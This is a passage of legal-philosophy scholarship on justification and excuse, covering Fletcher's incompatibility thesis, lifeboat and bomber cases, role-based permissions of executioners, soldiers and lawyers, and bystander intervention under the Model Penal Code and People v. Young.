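Fletcher's defence of the other half of the rule leads to the incompatibility thesis, which holds that at most one of two people fighting each other can be justified. As Schopp sets out the argument, other people have a duty not to interfere with a justified act. Two people who fight each interfere with the other, so they cannot both be justified, because each would then be justified in doing something he had a duty not to do.

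Fletcher wants this result because the law exists to suppress violence and must therefore make clear whose side third parties should take. If both fighters were justified, a police officer who held back either one would be interfering with justified conduct. Husak's complaint of circularity still stands, but the thesis can also be tested directly against cases.

Husak distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. The weak version is that if one party is justified in doing something, the other cannot be justified in stopping it. The strong version is that in every conflict one party is justified. Husak attributes the strong version to Fletcher because Fletcher wrote that an ideal criminal law must generate a solution in advance for every case. Husak notes, however, that another scholar reads Fletcher differently.

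The strong version is implausible. If two drunks attack each other with broken bottles at the same moment, neither is justified, and a police officer should stop both. Husak adds that the law need not prefer one side in every disagreement, since some disputes are private. His example is domestic quarrels, though he says the law should not be neutral about all of them. These points don't affect the weak version, which allows for conflicts in which nobody is justified.

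Under the weak version, it matters whether a reasonable mistake justifies an act or only excuses it. Suppose you realise what the dignitary thinks she has seen, but there is no time to explain. If her reasonable belief justified her in shooting, defending yourself would mean resisting a justified act, so you would have to let her kill you. Fletcher avoids this by treating reasonable mistakes as excuses. The Model Penal Code is hard to reconcile with his solution, because it describes defensive force as justifiable whenever the person using it believes it is necessary. If that belief also gave the dignitary a privilege, you would have no right of self-defence against her, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

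### One plank, one place in the lifeboat

The best-known counterexamples to the weak thesis involve two innocent people and only one means of survival. In a case Schopp collects, Fletcher's critic Joshua Dressler imagines two people swimming from a sinking ship towards a plank that will support only one. Dressler thinks it at least arguable that each is justified in fighting to keep the other off. In Husak's version, two passengers on the *Titanic* reach a lifeboat at the same moment and struggle over its last place. Husak holds that both are acting permissibly. It may be wrong for bystanders to help either of them, he says, but it does not follow that either passenger lacks a justification for assault.

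Like the two passengers who spot the same unreserved train seat, each of these people has a liberty to take the place and no claim-right to it. But a liberty to take a seat does not include a liberty to punch a rival for it, because people normally have a claim-right not to be hit. Husak's example works only if that claim-right gives way when both people will otherwise drown.

I think two people fighting over a place of safety can both be justified, contrary to Fletcher's view, but only if neither holds it yet. Suppose two swimmers need a plank that will carry only one. If one has already climbed on, the other may not drag him off, for the same reason that you may not crush the man in the alcove. The first swimmer may push the latecomer away, and only he is justified, as Fletcher would expect. If they arrive together, neither has a better claim to the plank, and it is hard to see why either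 should have to let go and drown.

Fletcher might respond, Husak suggests, by pointing to his definition of incompatible acts as acts that cannot be performed at the same time. Two people can struggle for a place at the same time, although only one can get it, so perhaps the thesis does not apply to the struggle. Husak rejects this as arbitrary, because an attacker can likewise attack while his victim tries to resist, and the two acts become incompatible only if one is described as succeeding. A thesis limited to successful acts would also be of little use to the police officer, who needs to know whose side to take during the fight.

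Fletcher could instead say that both passengers are merely excused. This gives the right verdict in court, since a judge would acquit whichever of them survived. But it implies that each acts wrongfully by trying to stay alive. Under the received rule, it also implies that a woman already in the boat who hauls her husband into the last place is complicit in a wrong and needs an excuse of her own. Husak seems more accurate in saying that both passengers are permitted to struggle and that there is no answer to whose side a stranger should take.

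Husak concedes that the incompatibility thesis is more plausible if "justified" means commendable and not just permissible. Neither passenger's success is more commendable than the other's, so on that reading neither is justified and the case does not refute the thesis. But the law would then need another name for conduct that is merely permissible.

### Liability and the lesser evil

The lifeboat case is unusual because only the lives of the two people in conflict are at stake. More often, someone harms an innocent person to prevent a greater harm to others. Rodin separates this from ordinary defence with two examples in which a man is justified in harming someone, but for different reasons. In the first, a man comes across a villain attacking an innocent victim and can save the victim only by killing the villain. In the second, a man rushing to save an infant from falling over a precipice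 knocks down a bystander and bruises his ribs.

The villain is liable to be killed, which means that he has lost his right not to be killed for as long as his death is needed to stop his attack. The rescuer therefore does not wrong him, and nobody owes his family an apology or compensation. The bystander has lost no rights. The rescuer infringes the bystander's right not to be knocked down, but has a lesser-evil justification because so much more is at stake, and so acts permissibly. Afterwards the rescuer owes the bystander an apology and perhaps some money.

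The two justifications also differ in how they treat numbers. If fifty villains attacked one victim, all fifty would be liable to be killed, even though fifty deaths are worse than one. A lesser-evil justification requires adding up the harms to everyone affected. Rodin makes a similar point about a surgeon on whom five patients' lives depend. If the villain is the surgeon, he is still liable to be killed, even though killing him would lead to more deaths than it prevented. But if the surgeon is the bystander, and the bruises from being knocked down would keep him from operating, the patients' deaths count against knocking him down.

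On Rodin's account, liability is always to a particular harm, so it makes no sense to say that a pickpocket is liable to be harmed without saying how badly. He may be liable to a shove but not to a bullet. Rodin lists fourteen factors that bear on this, eight about the person who threatens harm and six about the defender. They include the size of the threatened harm, each party's intentions and whether either has a special duty of care. Some factors count by degrees when only property is at stake but not when life is. If your faulty watering system is certain to do $100 of damage to my carpet, I may do up to $100 of damage to stop it, but the limit is lower if the chance of a flood is one in ten. Yet I may kill someone to stop him playing Russian roulette with my head, even if only one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded.

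This distinction explains why the no-resistance rule seems so obvious in the case of the robber. He may not fight back because the woman is not infringing any of his rights. But the distinction cannot explain why someone harmed under a lesser-evil justification should submit, because that person still has all his rights.

Still, such a victim sometimes has to submit. In Lynch's example of the forest fire, the farmer who owns the cornfield may not use force to stop someone from burning it to save the town, and the bystander at the precipice may not trip the rescuer to save his own ribs. A plausible explanation is that each of them ought to accept the loss. If the farmer could save the town by burning the corn himself, he would have a duty to do it, so he can hardly have a right to fight off a neighbour who does it for him. But most people do not believe that anyone has a duty to die to save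 strangers, so this reasoning gives no grounds for requiring an innocent person to stand still while somebody kills him.

### The bomber

The hardest version of the problem comes from the ethics of war. A pilot fighting for a just cause is about to bomb an ammunition factory. He knows the explosion will kill five innocent people who live next door. He does not intend their deaths, but he cannot destroy the factory without causing them, and destroying it will save many more lives. The five have an anti-aircraft gun. May they shoot him down?

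McMahan denies that the pilot is liable to be killed. As Rodin reports his view, a justification that holds all things considered defeats liability. It would be strange if a person could lose his right to life by doing what morality permits or even requires.

Rodin is not persuaded. He accepts only for the sake of argument that the bombing is permissible, since he thinks the limits on killing civilians as a side effect should be much stricter than most people suppose. He points out that a justification does not remove every kind of liability. If I am morally required to give money to Oxfam and the donation puts me into overdraft, I still have to repay the bank. My duty to give to charity is not the bank's concern, and Rodin thinks the reasons for the bombing are likewise not the five civilians' concern. The pilot is infringing their rights, so he may be liable to the force they need to uphold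 those rights. Rodin also suggests that the right not to be killed is partly reciprocal, in which case someone who infringes it, even with justification, weakens his own claim to its protection.

The analogy with the bank is limited. A borrower with a good excuse for running up a debt still owes it, because somebody has to bear the cost and it is fair that the borrower should. The pilot might owe the survivors compensation for the same reason, but it is a much larger step to say that he has lost his right not to be killed. The argument from reciprocity is better because it bears directly on the right to life, but it does not distinguish a pilot who regards the five deaths as a terrible loss from a murderer who does not care. Rodin partly meets this objection by suggesting that unintended harm generally creates less liability than intended harm.

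His conclusion that the pilot is liable also means only that the civilians would not wrong the pilot by shooting him. Shooting might still be wrong because of everyone the mission would save. Conversely, McMahan's claim that the pilot is not liable does not by itself show that the civilians must not shoot. The civilians are not liable to be killed either, and that does not make it wrong for the pilot to drop his bombs. Killing someone who is not liable can sometimes be justified, but it needs some other ground.

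The civilians cannot claim a lesser-evil justification, because shooting down the plane would save five people but kill many more. They would need an agent-relative permission, one they have because of who they are in the situation. The most natural candidate is a permission to give their own lives more weight than strangers' lives. Dressler relies on a similar thought in a case Schopp describes, in which someone can save a thousand innocent children only by killing one innocent man. Dressler thinks it plausible that the rescuer would be justified in killing the man and that the man would be justified in using deadly force to defend himself. If so, both would be acting rightly, and the incompatibility thesis would be false. Dressler attributes the conflict to values that have no common measure.

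If the five civilians have an agent-relative permission, other people do not automatically share it. A stranger standing beside the gun has no special reason to prefer these five to the larger number the bombing will save, so he should leave the gun alone. The mother of one of the five does have such a reason, but it remains an open question whether her permission to favour her child extends to killing the pilot. Husak left the same kind of question open about the friend with the ladder.

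Rodin's approach treats third parties differently in theory, because a person who is liable to defensive force is liable whoever uses it. A stranger who shot down the plane would not wrong the pilot. But the lives the mission would save count as much against the stranger's shot as against the civilians', and he cannot justify his by a threat to his own life. On either account, strangers should not intervene against the pilot unless the mission would do too little good to outweigh the deaths.

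### Fletcher's best reply

The case of the bomber and the thousand children is less of a problem for Fletcher than it first appears. He can agree that nobody should punish the civilians for firing their gun, and say that they are excused because few people could watch a bomb fall towards their home without trying to stop it. An excuse is enough for a criminal court to acquit them, and it implies that others should not help them shoot.

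He can add that a law which justified both sides would permit the fighting to continue after the first shot. If the civilians may shoot at the pilot, and he is still justified, then the pilot may presumably fire back to complete his mission. The civilians may then defend themselves against that, and the outcome will depend on who has the better weapons. Schopp raises a similar worry about escaped prisoners and the guards who chase them, though he does not think it decisive, because preventing violence is only one of several purposes of criminal law.

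This is a strong argument about what a legal system should announce in advance, but I find it less convincing as a description of what the civilians do. To plead an excuse, the five would have to concede that they acted wrongfully, and they have no reason to. They saw that a man was about to kill them for the benefit of other people, and they defended themselves without panicking or misunderstanding the situation. Fletcher's reply is even weaker in the lifeboat case, because there is no greater good on either side and so no clear answer for the law to protect.

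Schopp offers a narrower version of the no-resistance rule that avoids some of these difficulties. In his example, a thug called Spike attacks a nun with a tire iron, and a passer-by named Dudley comes to her rescue. As Dudley raises his fist, Spike could drop to the ground and surrender, or a police officer could step in and arrest Spike. Either act would interfere with Dudley's justified use of force by making it unnecessary, but neither would be wrong. Spike may not, however, hit Dudley and plead self-defence. On Schopp's account, Dudley's justification means only that his punch, being lawful, gives nobody else a licence to use force that would otherwise be illegal.

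In that narrower form, the rule applies fully to people who are liable to the force used against them. The robber may run away or surrender, but he may not hit the woman back, and nobody who understands what is happening may hit her on his behalf. The farmer has done nothing to lose protection, but he too must let the corn burn, because he ought to bear the loss and the town can compensate him. Strangers must not interfere with the pilot as long as his mission really is the lesser evil, but the five people in the house next door are not required to let him kill them.

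## Does a permission that comes with a role extend to people outside it?

The people living next to the ammunition factory may have a reason to fire at the pilot that a stranger beside them lacks. If two people with the same gun can differ in what they are permitted to do, so can a main actor and a helper. Husak uses this possibility to argue against the half of the received rule that lets anyone assist a justified act. His argument bears on roles because police officers, gaolers and lawyers also have permissions that most people lack.

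### The mother and the tram

A runaway tram is heading for an infant. Her mother can switch it to another track, where it will kill an innocent stranger instead. Husak thinks the mother is probably justified in switching it, perhaps even if two strangers are on the other track. As with the father who burgles a house for his child's sake, he thinks the law should not demand so great a sacrifice. He does not claim that switching the tram produces a better result.

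Suppose the lever is too stiff for the mother and a passer-by offers to help. He loses no more if the tram kills the infant than if it kills the stranger. The mother's permission comes from what she would have to give up, so he does not acquire it by helping her. Husak concludes that the mother can be justified when her helper is not, which is impossible under the received rule. The argument depends on reading "justified" as "permissible". Husak accepts that if her act were commendable, the law should probably let others join in, but lawmakers can tolerate an act without wanting more people to take part in it.

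Husak argues that a rule is impartial enough if it gives every parent the same permission. He is answering the possible objection that if justifications are objective, as Fletcher and Robinson insist, they cannot value one child above another person. The law would be treating the infant's life as more valuable only if it let anyone divert the tram to save her.

The Model Penal Code gives the mother no defence. Nobody has threatened her, so she cannot plead duress, and exchanging one death for another is not a lesser evil. Husak expects prosecutors would choose not to charge her. The legal scholar Andrew von Hirsch would excuse people who break the law to save their own lives, on the grounds that each life is as important as any other and it is unjust to sacrifice one person for the rest. Husak replies that an excuse would imply that the mother had a duty to let her daughter die, which he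 denies.

But having no duty to give up one's child is different from being permitted to kill somebody else to keep her. Saving the child kills the person on the other track, and an excuse seems a more natural defence for that than Husak allows. His wider point still holds in milder cases. A mother with the only boat on a flooded river may row to her own daughter before two other children, whereas a stranger with the same boat ought to row to the two first.

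Relationships can also affect who may interfere. In another of Husak's examples, a man in his own home is about to kill an attacker in justified self-defence. He could retreat safely but does not have to, because he is at home. The attacker's husband drags the defender to safety against his will. Husak suggests that the marriage might make this permissible, although a person with no connection to the attacker would have no right to do it.

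### Does the argument carry over to roles?

Husak took the term "role-differentiated" from the ethics of professions. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom had used it to describe lawyers' behaviour, meaning that their role often lets them set aside moral considerations that would otherwise be relevant or even decisive. Husak applies it to parents and friends, and even to the way people favour themselves. If a professional role resembles parenthood, its permissions should have the same limit. A lawyer's loyalty to her client might permit her to press a claim that a neighbour with no such tie should take no part in.

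Many roles differ from parenthood, however. The mother's permission does not depend on her doing more good than harm, but societies have police officers and firefighters because of the good they do. Husak himself says that if an act is justified by its good consequences, the law should encourage others to help bring them about. A firefighter who breaks down a door to reach a fire serves an interest that the whole street shares, and so does a neighbour who holds the ladder.

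Holding an office can even take away the permission to be partial. Husak notes that a judge may not favour a litigant who is a friend, though outside the courtroom the judge may favour friends as much as anyone else may. There would be no reason to have judges if they used their powers to favour people close to them, as the mother does at the tram switch.

When a role is justified by the good it does, everyone has a reason to support it, but that reason does not by itself permit them to do the role's work. For example, everyone in a town may have good reason to want its courts' sentences carried out without being entitled to carry one out themselves.

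### The executioner

Suppose a country has the death penalty, leaving aside whether any country should. A court has sentenced a man to death and his appeals have failed, but the executioner is late for the execution. A volunteer from the crowd pulls the lever instead. The prisoner dies when and how the court ordered, but the volunteer has no defence to murder.

His act has the same results as the executioner's would have had, so the results cannot explain the difference. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, argues that an act is legally justified only if someone with the power to decide that it is justified has validly done so, and the person who then carries it out has the right role. Even an official with the right role is not justified if he acts too early. A prison officer who imposes a punishment before the court passes sentence is a vigilante, even if the court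 later orders the same punishment.

Thorburn makes this point against Fletcher, who wrote that if an act is objectively right, "anyone is licensed to do it". Thorburn's counterexample is the Minutemen, private citizens who patrolled the American border on their own initiative. They might detain the same people in the same way as border police and still be committing crimes.

Often one person makes a decision and others carry it out. A ship's captain decides in a storm that the passengers' luggage must go overboard, and the crew throw it. Parents agree to an operation on their child, and surgeons perform it. A justice of the peace issues a search warrant, and police officers enter the house. In each case the decision gives those who carry it out a permission they did not have before. A passenger who threw a trunk overboard on his own initiative would need some other defence, such as necessity.

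People who help an executioner do nothing wrong if the execution is lawful, because an accessory's guilt derives from a wrong by the main actor. This applies to the carpenter who built the scaffold and the assistant who ties the prisoner's hands. But Greenawalt's further idea, that if an act is justified other people could properly do it themselves, fails here because the carpenter may not take the executioner's place.

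Thorburn argues for limiting such powers to a few people. Consent gives people power over their own affairs, but a justification lets one person decide what happens to another's body or property. A free society can accept this only if it controls who decides and on what grounds. He compares officials to fiduciaries, such as trustees and parents, whom the law requires to use their powers for the benefit of the people in their charge. A court can later check whether an official had jurisdiction and decided reasonably, but the volunteer from the crowd had no authority for it to review.

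### Does every justification involve authority?

Thorburn applies his account to all justifications, including self-defence. He thinks that when the woman with the iron bar hits the robber, she acts as a temporary public official, exercising a legal power to decide that force is justified.

Gardner (2010), in *Justification under Authority*, replies that Thorburn is right about arrest and wrong about self-defence. Authority is the power to change what other people are required or permitted to do. An arresting officer has this power, but the woman only uses a permission that the law already gives her. In English law, the court decides for itself whether her blows were necessary and proportionate, whatever she thought. The law leaves her to decide only whether to defend herself and, within the court's limits, how much force to use.

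Gardner (2004), in *Fletcher on Offences and Defences*, describes the permission that a justification gives as a "cancelling permission". A criminal prohibition is a reason not to do something, combined with an instruction to ignore competing reasons. Someone in a hurry has a reason to take a stranger's bicycle, but the law of theft does not let him rely on it. A justification lets certain competing reasons count again, without creating a duty to commit the offence. Those reasons must still outweigh the reasons against the act.

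This is also a way to understand exclusive roles, although Gardner does not use it that way. The law can readmit a reason for some people and not for others. The executioner may act on the reason that the court has ordered the killing, but the prohibition on killing still excludes that reason for the volunteer.

Gardner also objects to treating citizens who defend themselves as public officials. He relies on the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, whose doctrine he sets out at the start of *Criminals in Uniform*. According to Dicey, every official, from the prime minister down to a constable, answers for acts done without legal justification as any other citizen does. On this view, the executioner comes before a criminal court as an ordinary man accused of homicide, and the court asks only whether he had the power he claims at the time of the killing.

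Gardner's argument about self-defence is stronger than Thorburn's. If the robber had knocked the woman unconscious, the passer-by would have been permitted to hit him with the bar without waiting for her to decide anything. Thorburn could reply that the passer-by would then be a temporary official too. But if everyone who sees a robbery holds the office, being an official no longer explains why one person may act when another may not. Thorburn's account works for the executioner because very few people hold that office.

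### What a valid arrest changes

The two largely agree about arrest. Gardner explains that a valid arrest gives the suspect a duty not to resist, third parties a duty not to obstruct, and the police permission to detain the suspect and sometimes to search. If the officer then uses force, a court must still find that it was necessary and proportionate. Excessive force is not justified, though in English law it does not invalidate the arrest.

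Gardner argues that an officer who arrests an innocent person on reasonable suspicion can be justified, not just excused. The officer has to be right about whether the conditions for a valid arrest are met, and reasonable suspicion is one of them, but he does not have to be right about the suspect's guilt. If he reasonably suspects one man and seizes another who looks like him, Gardner thinks this is arguably not a valid arrest in English law, in which case the force used is at most excused. Ordinary citizens have less room for error, because in many common-law jurisdictions they can validly arrest someone for a past offence only if somebody really committed it.

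The received rule implies that the man seized by mistake may fight back. In *John Bad Elk v. United States* (1900), the United States Supreme Court similarly accepted that a person could use reasonable force to resist an unlawful arrest. The Model Penal Code, by contrast, does not justify using force to resist an arrest that the person knows a peace officer is making, even if the arrest is unlawful (section 3.04(2)(a)(i)). The Code needs this express exception because an unlawful arrest would otherwise count as unlawful force.

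The arrest is still unlawful despite the exception, and the man can challenge it in court and sue. But he may not use force to resist it. Nor may his friends use force for him, because section 3.05 limits the right to defend another person to what the defender could do in self-defence. According to the drafters' commentary, the bar applies to force used to prevent an arrest, and a person may still protect himself against bodily injury, for example when an officer unlawfully threatens to shoot him.

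The Code treats helpers whom an officer summons differently from those who join in unasked. Suppose an officer is struggling to handcuff a man outside a bar for a petty offence. The officer has no warrant, and local law requires one for such an arrest. A customer comes to help, knowing that the offence is petty and that the officer has no warrant, but not that the law requires one.

If the officer called the customer over, section 3.07(4) justifies the customer in using whatever force a lawful arrest would have allowed, provided he does not believe the arrest is unlawful. If the customer volunteered, he must believe the arrest is lawful, and the arrest must be one that would be lawful if the facts were as he believes. The volunteer fails this test because he understands the facts correctly but is mistaken about the law. Under section 3.09, the officer would also lose his justification if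 he made the same mistake of law. The summoned customer can therefore be justified in helping with an arrest that the officer was not justified in making.

That result makes more sense as a rule about who should bear the risk of a mistake, since it makes no sense if the helper's position simply derives from the main actor's. Someone an officer summons has little time to ask about warrants, and several American states have made it an offence to refuse, whereas a volunteer chose to get involved.

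Helping an officer can also give someone a permission that he would lack on his own. Under Section 3.07(2)(b), only peace officers and people assisting someone they believe to be one may use deadly force to make an arrest. The arrest must also be for a felony, among other conditions. A private citizen pursuing the same felon alone may not use deadly force to arrest him.

### Resisting officials

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks the law gives officials far too much protection. In his 2018 book *When All Else Fails*, he argues that people may use force, deception or sabotage to resist injustice by a government agent under the same conditions as they may to resist injustice by a private person. He calls this the moral parity thesis. Force must still be necessary and proportionate.

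Brennan argues from pairs of cases. In the first case of one pair, a masked man opens fire on children in a park, and a bystander shoots him. In the second, a police officer fires into a minivan with children inside after a traffic stop. Most people think the bystander may shoot the masked man, and Brennan asks why a badge would make it wrong to shoot the officer. The officer's authority cannot be the reason, because even a legitimate government has no authority to shoot children over a traffic stop.

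The case for deference is strongest when the injustice is less extreme. Someone the police arrest unlawfully, unlike a private kidnapper's victim, gets a hearing before a judge and can usually get a lawyer and go free, whereas fighting the officers may leave somebody dead. People are also poor judges of whether their own arrest is lawful, and many who are certain it isn't will be wrong. If an officer expects suspects to resist whenever they think an arrest is unlawful, he has a reason to draw a gun first.

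This argument works only if the hearing can put things right. A hearing can correct a case of mistaken identity, but it can't undo the deaths of the children in the minivan, and it won't correct an arrest under an unjust law, because the court will apply the same law. The Code already lets people protect themselves against unlawful deadly force, so Brennan and the drafters disagree less about the minivan than his attack on immunity suggests. They do disagree about someone arrested for, say, possessing a drug that ought to be legal. Brennan would allow that person to resist proportionately if nothing less would work.

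His position is persuasive about what the officer deserves, since an officer who enforces a seriously unjust law wrongs the person he arrests. But it is much riskier as a rule for everyone to follow, because people disagree about which laws are unjust. That risk alone can justify a duty not to fight the police in ordinary cases. Such a duty protects good and bad arrests alike, but it gives nobody a reason to help an officer make an arrest they know to be unlawful.

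### Superior orders

A judge can review a bad arrest the next day, but a family whose farmhouse has been shelled has no such remedy. Suppose the commander knows that only civilians are inside, but the gunner believes that enemy troops are there because he assumes his commander would not give the order otherwise.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, allows someone who committed a crime under orders to use the order as a defence only if he had a legal obligation to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The article always treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the defence is mainly relevant to war crimes.

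Article 33 relieves the gunner of criminal responsibility without making the order lawful. It doesn't contain the words "justification" or "excuse", but it works like an excuse because it depends on what the gunner knew and was obliged to do. The commander remains guilty. Under the generally accepted rule, the family and anyone defending them may fire back at the gun. A second soldier who loads it can plead Article 33 only if he meets its conditions himself. A civilian driver who brings the shells, knowing who is in the house, is not protected by the gunner's ignorance.

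The philosopher David Estlund defends a stronger claim in his 2007 article *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*. He compares a soldier to a gaoler who thinks a jury has convicted an innocent man. If the trial was fair, the gaoler should not act on his own opinion and release the prisoner, because the jury had the authority to decide and made an honest mistake. Estlund argues that a soldier can be in the same position when a legitimate state has taken proper care in deciding whether a war is just but reached the wrong answer. The soldier then has a duty to obey and is justified in fighting, although the war is unjust. The argument does not cover orders so clearly wrong that no honest process could have produced them, or a commander who knows that the farmhouse holds only civilians.

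In a variation on the example, the commander has examined the evidence carefully and honestly believes that the house is an enemy post. If Estlund's argument extends from decisions about going to war to orders of this kind, the gunner is justified. The received rule would then forbid the family to defend themselves, which is very hard to accept, because they took no part in the procedure that produced the order and owe the commander's state no obedience. The innocent prisoner, by contrast, lives under the courts that convicted him, had a chance to answer the charge and can still appeal, so there is at least an argument that he should not attack his gaoler. A duty to obey can justify the person who has it, but it doesn't follow that people outside the relationship must put up with the result.

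McMahan would deny the gunner even that much, since he holds that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally act wrongly, whatever their orders. If the gunner's duty to his state is owed only to his fellow citizens, it is hard to see how it could permit him to kill an outsider. Estlund's argument is strongest for the gaoler, because the prisoner belongs to the community whose procedures went wrong.

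Estlund's argument extends only to helpers who are under the same authority. The soldier who loads the gun is under the same command and has the same justification. A foreign volunteer who joins because he likes fighting is under no orders. He might reasonably trust the state's judgement that the house is an enemy post, but then his defence rests on his own belief about the facts.

### Lawyers and their opponents

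Executioners and gunners act against people who are not supposed to stop them, but a lawyer works in a system that expects the other side to oppose her. The lawyer who sues for the neighbour's house may press a valid claim that she thinks is unjust, and the neighbour's lawyer may do everything the rules allow to defeat it.

As with the unreserved train seat, the lawyer has a liberty to try to win but no claim-right that her opponent let her win. She does have claim-rights against some kinds of interference, such as threatening her witnesses or blocking the courtroom door. The neighbour's friends may still pay for his defence and give truthful evidence. If the received rule meant that nobody may resist a justified lawsuit, it would forbid the defence that makes the lawsuit fair.

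In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the legal philosopher David Luban examines whether the role really gives lawyers a moral permission. A lawyer defends what she did by pointing to a duty of her role, then defends the duty by showing that the role needs it, the role by showing that the adversary system needs it, and the system by showing that it is good. Luban calls this defence the "adversary system excuse", although in the sense used here it is a claim of justification. He accepts this form of reasoning but insists that every step has to hold. In his view the system has a strong justification in criminal defence, where it protects individuals against the state. In civil cases he thinks it is justified mainly because the alternatives are not clearly better and changing systems would be disruptive, and that this is too weak to justify seriously harming an innocent opponent.

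Arthur Applbaum is more sceptical. His *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for the king, beheaded him in 1793 and went on to execute leaders of the Revolution. Applbaum has Sanson defend himself with arguments that modern lawyers use, and finds them uncomfortable coming from an executioner. One is that the role changes what the act is, so that Sanson was carrying out sentences and not killing people. Applbaum replies that he was doing both. Similarly, a lawyer who misleads a jury has still misled them even if she calls it advocacy. Applbaum argues that institutions cannot ordinarily make an otherwise wrong act morally permissible just by writing rules for a role.

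Applbaum's objection is convincing against a lawyer who only points to the rules. It is less damaging to Luban's defence, which requires the rules to be justified by what they achieve. They are supposed, partly, to ensure a fair contest. If the neighbour cannot afford a lawyer and does not understand the papers, nobody tests the claim, and there is much less reason to let his opponent press it without asking whether it is just.

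The lawyer's paralegal and expert witnesses may help her within the same limits, because the system allows each side a team. The neighbour's lawyer may not, because he has promised loyalty to the neighbour, and neither may the judge. Outsiders do not have to stay neutral, however. A friend of the neighbour who refuses to lend the lawyer an office violates none of her rights.

### Who may assist and who may resist

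A job can include several kinds of permission, so whether others share a permission depends on the act, not the job title. A police officer making an arrest uses authority that bystanders lack. If she finds her own son in a burning house, she may have a parent's reason to reach him first, although her duties as an officer may limit how far she can act on it. When she asks a court to keep a suspect in custody, the suspect's lawyer is entitled to oppose her.

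| Kind of role-based permission | May others assist? | May others resist? |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusive authority:** the executioner or the arresting officer | Yes, within the limits of the authority, but they may not take the role-holder's place. Someone whom the officer summons may have more protection than a volunteer. | Not by force if the authority is valid, though they may challenge it in court. The Model Penal Code also bars force against a known officer's unlawful arrest, but not self-protection against unlawful deadly force. |
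| **Agent-relative permission:** the mother at the tram switch | Only if they have a similar relationship or a justification of their own. | The person in danger may, and perhaps those close to him. Strangers need a reason of their own, such as saving more lives. |
| **Adversarial role:** the lawyer pressing a claim | Yes, if they are free to join that side and keep to the rules. | Yes. The opponent and his supporters may oppose the claim within the rules, but may not use threats or sabotage. |

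## What should a bystander do who cannot tell whether the act is justified?

On a Friday afternoon in midtown Manhattan, Gerald Young saw two white men of 45 or 50 pulling at a Black teenager, who was crying and had nearly lost his trousers. Young knew none of them and didn't ask what had happened. He came out of the crowd, punched one man about the head, then fell on the other and injured his kneecap. The men were plain-clothes detectives, Driscoll and Murphy, making a lawful arrest. The teenager, McGriff, had been arguing with a motorist and had refused to get out of the road.

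In *People v. Young* (1962), nobody disputed that Young did not know the men were police. A court convicted him of third-degree assault, an appeal court reversed the conviction, and the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, restored it by five votes to two.

Young was both a helper and a resister, since he assisted McGriff by fighting the detectives. He could have applied the received rule if he had known whether the arrest was lawful, but he did not even know that it was an arrest.

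### Acting at one's peril

The majority followed the rule then accepted in most American states, that a rescuer stands in the shoes of the person he rescues. McGriff had no right to fight off a lawful arrest, so Young had no right to do it for him. Under this rule, two rescuers can see the same thing and act the same way, and the one who happens to be wrong is guilty of assault.

The judges added that mistakes were irrelevant because third-degree assault requires only that the defendant knowingly strike a blow. That is a poor argument, because the woman with the iron bar also knowingly struck a blow, and this shows only that she did what the offence describes, not that she lacks a defence. Judge Froessel noted in dissent that New York already gave a defence to someone who killed in the reasonable but mistaken belief that the dead man was about to commit a felony or seriously injure another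 person. He found it odd that the majority denied the same defence to someone who only used his fists.

Justice Valente made the best case for the conviction, in his dissent when *People v. Young* was before the lower court. New York relied on large numbers of plain-clothes officers, and he thought it dangerous to let strangers attack them on a snap judgement and go free. But a rescuer who does not know he is looking at an arrest cannot make an exception for arrests. Punishing mistaken rescuers can therefore protect detectives only by discouraging everyone from helping anyone, including people who really are being beaten in the street. A detective can also protect himself fairly easily by making sure the crowd sees his badge.

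In the same year as the decision, the American Law Institute adopted its Model Penal Code. Section 3.05 replaces the older rule with a test based on what the rescuer believes. He may use force to protect someone else if three conditions are met. He would be justified in using that much force to protect himself against the injury he believes threatens the other person, the other person would be entitled to use such force if the facts were as the rescuer believes, and the rescuer believes that his intervention is necessary. Under section 3.09, a rescuer who forms his belief carelessly can still be guilty of an offence that requires only carelessness.

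Valente had a draft of this section in front of him and thought it would make no difference. The drafters said they were treating the defence of strangers like the defence of oneself, and McGriff could not lawfully have hit the detectives. That overlooks the second condition, which asks what McGriff could have done if the facts had been as Young believed. If two thugs had been beating him, he could have fought back. (The Code's bar on resisting a known officer's arrest would not have mattered, because Young did not know.)

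The change also affected people with better reasons than Young to intervene. In September 1975 Elmer Ray Penn went with three of his brothers to watch a fourth play football in Seattle. A brawl broke out after the game, and Penn said he saw a man named Cannon, holding a football helmet, chasing his brother. Penn took a piece of metal from his car and hit Cannon from behind, fracturing his skull. Penn said he did not know that his brother had attacked Cannon's son.

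In *State v. Penn*, Justice Dolliver (1977) held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that Penn had no greater rights than the brother he was defending. Dolliver adopted section 3.05 for Washington State and added a requirement that the rescuer's fear be reasonable. He admitted that under the new rule an innocent person defending himself might be hurt, and nobody punished, merely because appearances were against him. He thought this a lesser evil than convicting an innocent rescuer of a serious crime.

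New York's legislature abandoned the older rule too. Its statute, *Justification; use of physical force in defense of a person* (New York State Senate), protects anyone who reasonably believes that force is necessary to defend a third person from unlawful force. The state's courts have since had to adjust other rules to fit. A person who starts a fight usually cannot claim self-defence, but in *People v Walker*, Judge Stein (2015) agreed that the standard jury instruction on this rule misstates the law for someone who says he joined a fight that began before he arrived.

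### Does a reasonable mistake justify or only excuse?

If a jury thought Young's mistake reasonable, he would go free under the modern statute, but that would not settle whether he acted rightly. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that the facts justify an act has what theorists call a putative justification. Fletcher and Robinson treat it as an excuse. Greenawalt thinks it can be a real justification and uses Young's case to argue this.

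In *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*, Hurd (1999) sets out and then attacks Greenawalt's view that an act is justified if it is warranted, meaning that the actor had good reasons for it at the time. On this view, Young deserves praise, and society should want others who see what he saw to do the same. In another of Greenawalt's examples, which Schopp reports, a forest ranger burns a section of woodland because he reasonably but wrongly concludes that only a firebreak will save a town. The ranger made the best choice anyone could have made, so it seems strange to say that he needs an excuse.

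Both views allow the detectives to fight back. Fletcher and Robinson can allow this while keeping the received rule that nobody may resist a justified act. They can also allow it for someone facing the dignitary who thinks she has seen a pistol. Greenawalt has to give up the rule because he thinks Young and the detectives were both justified.

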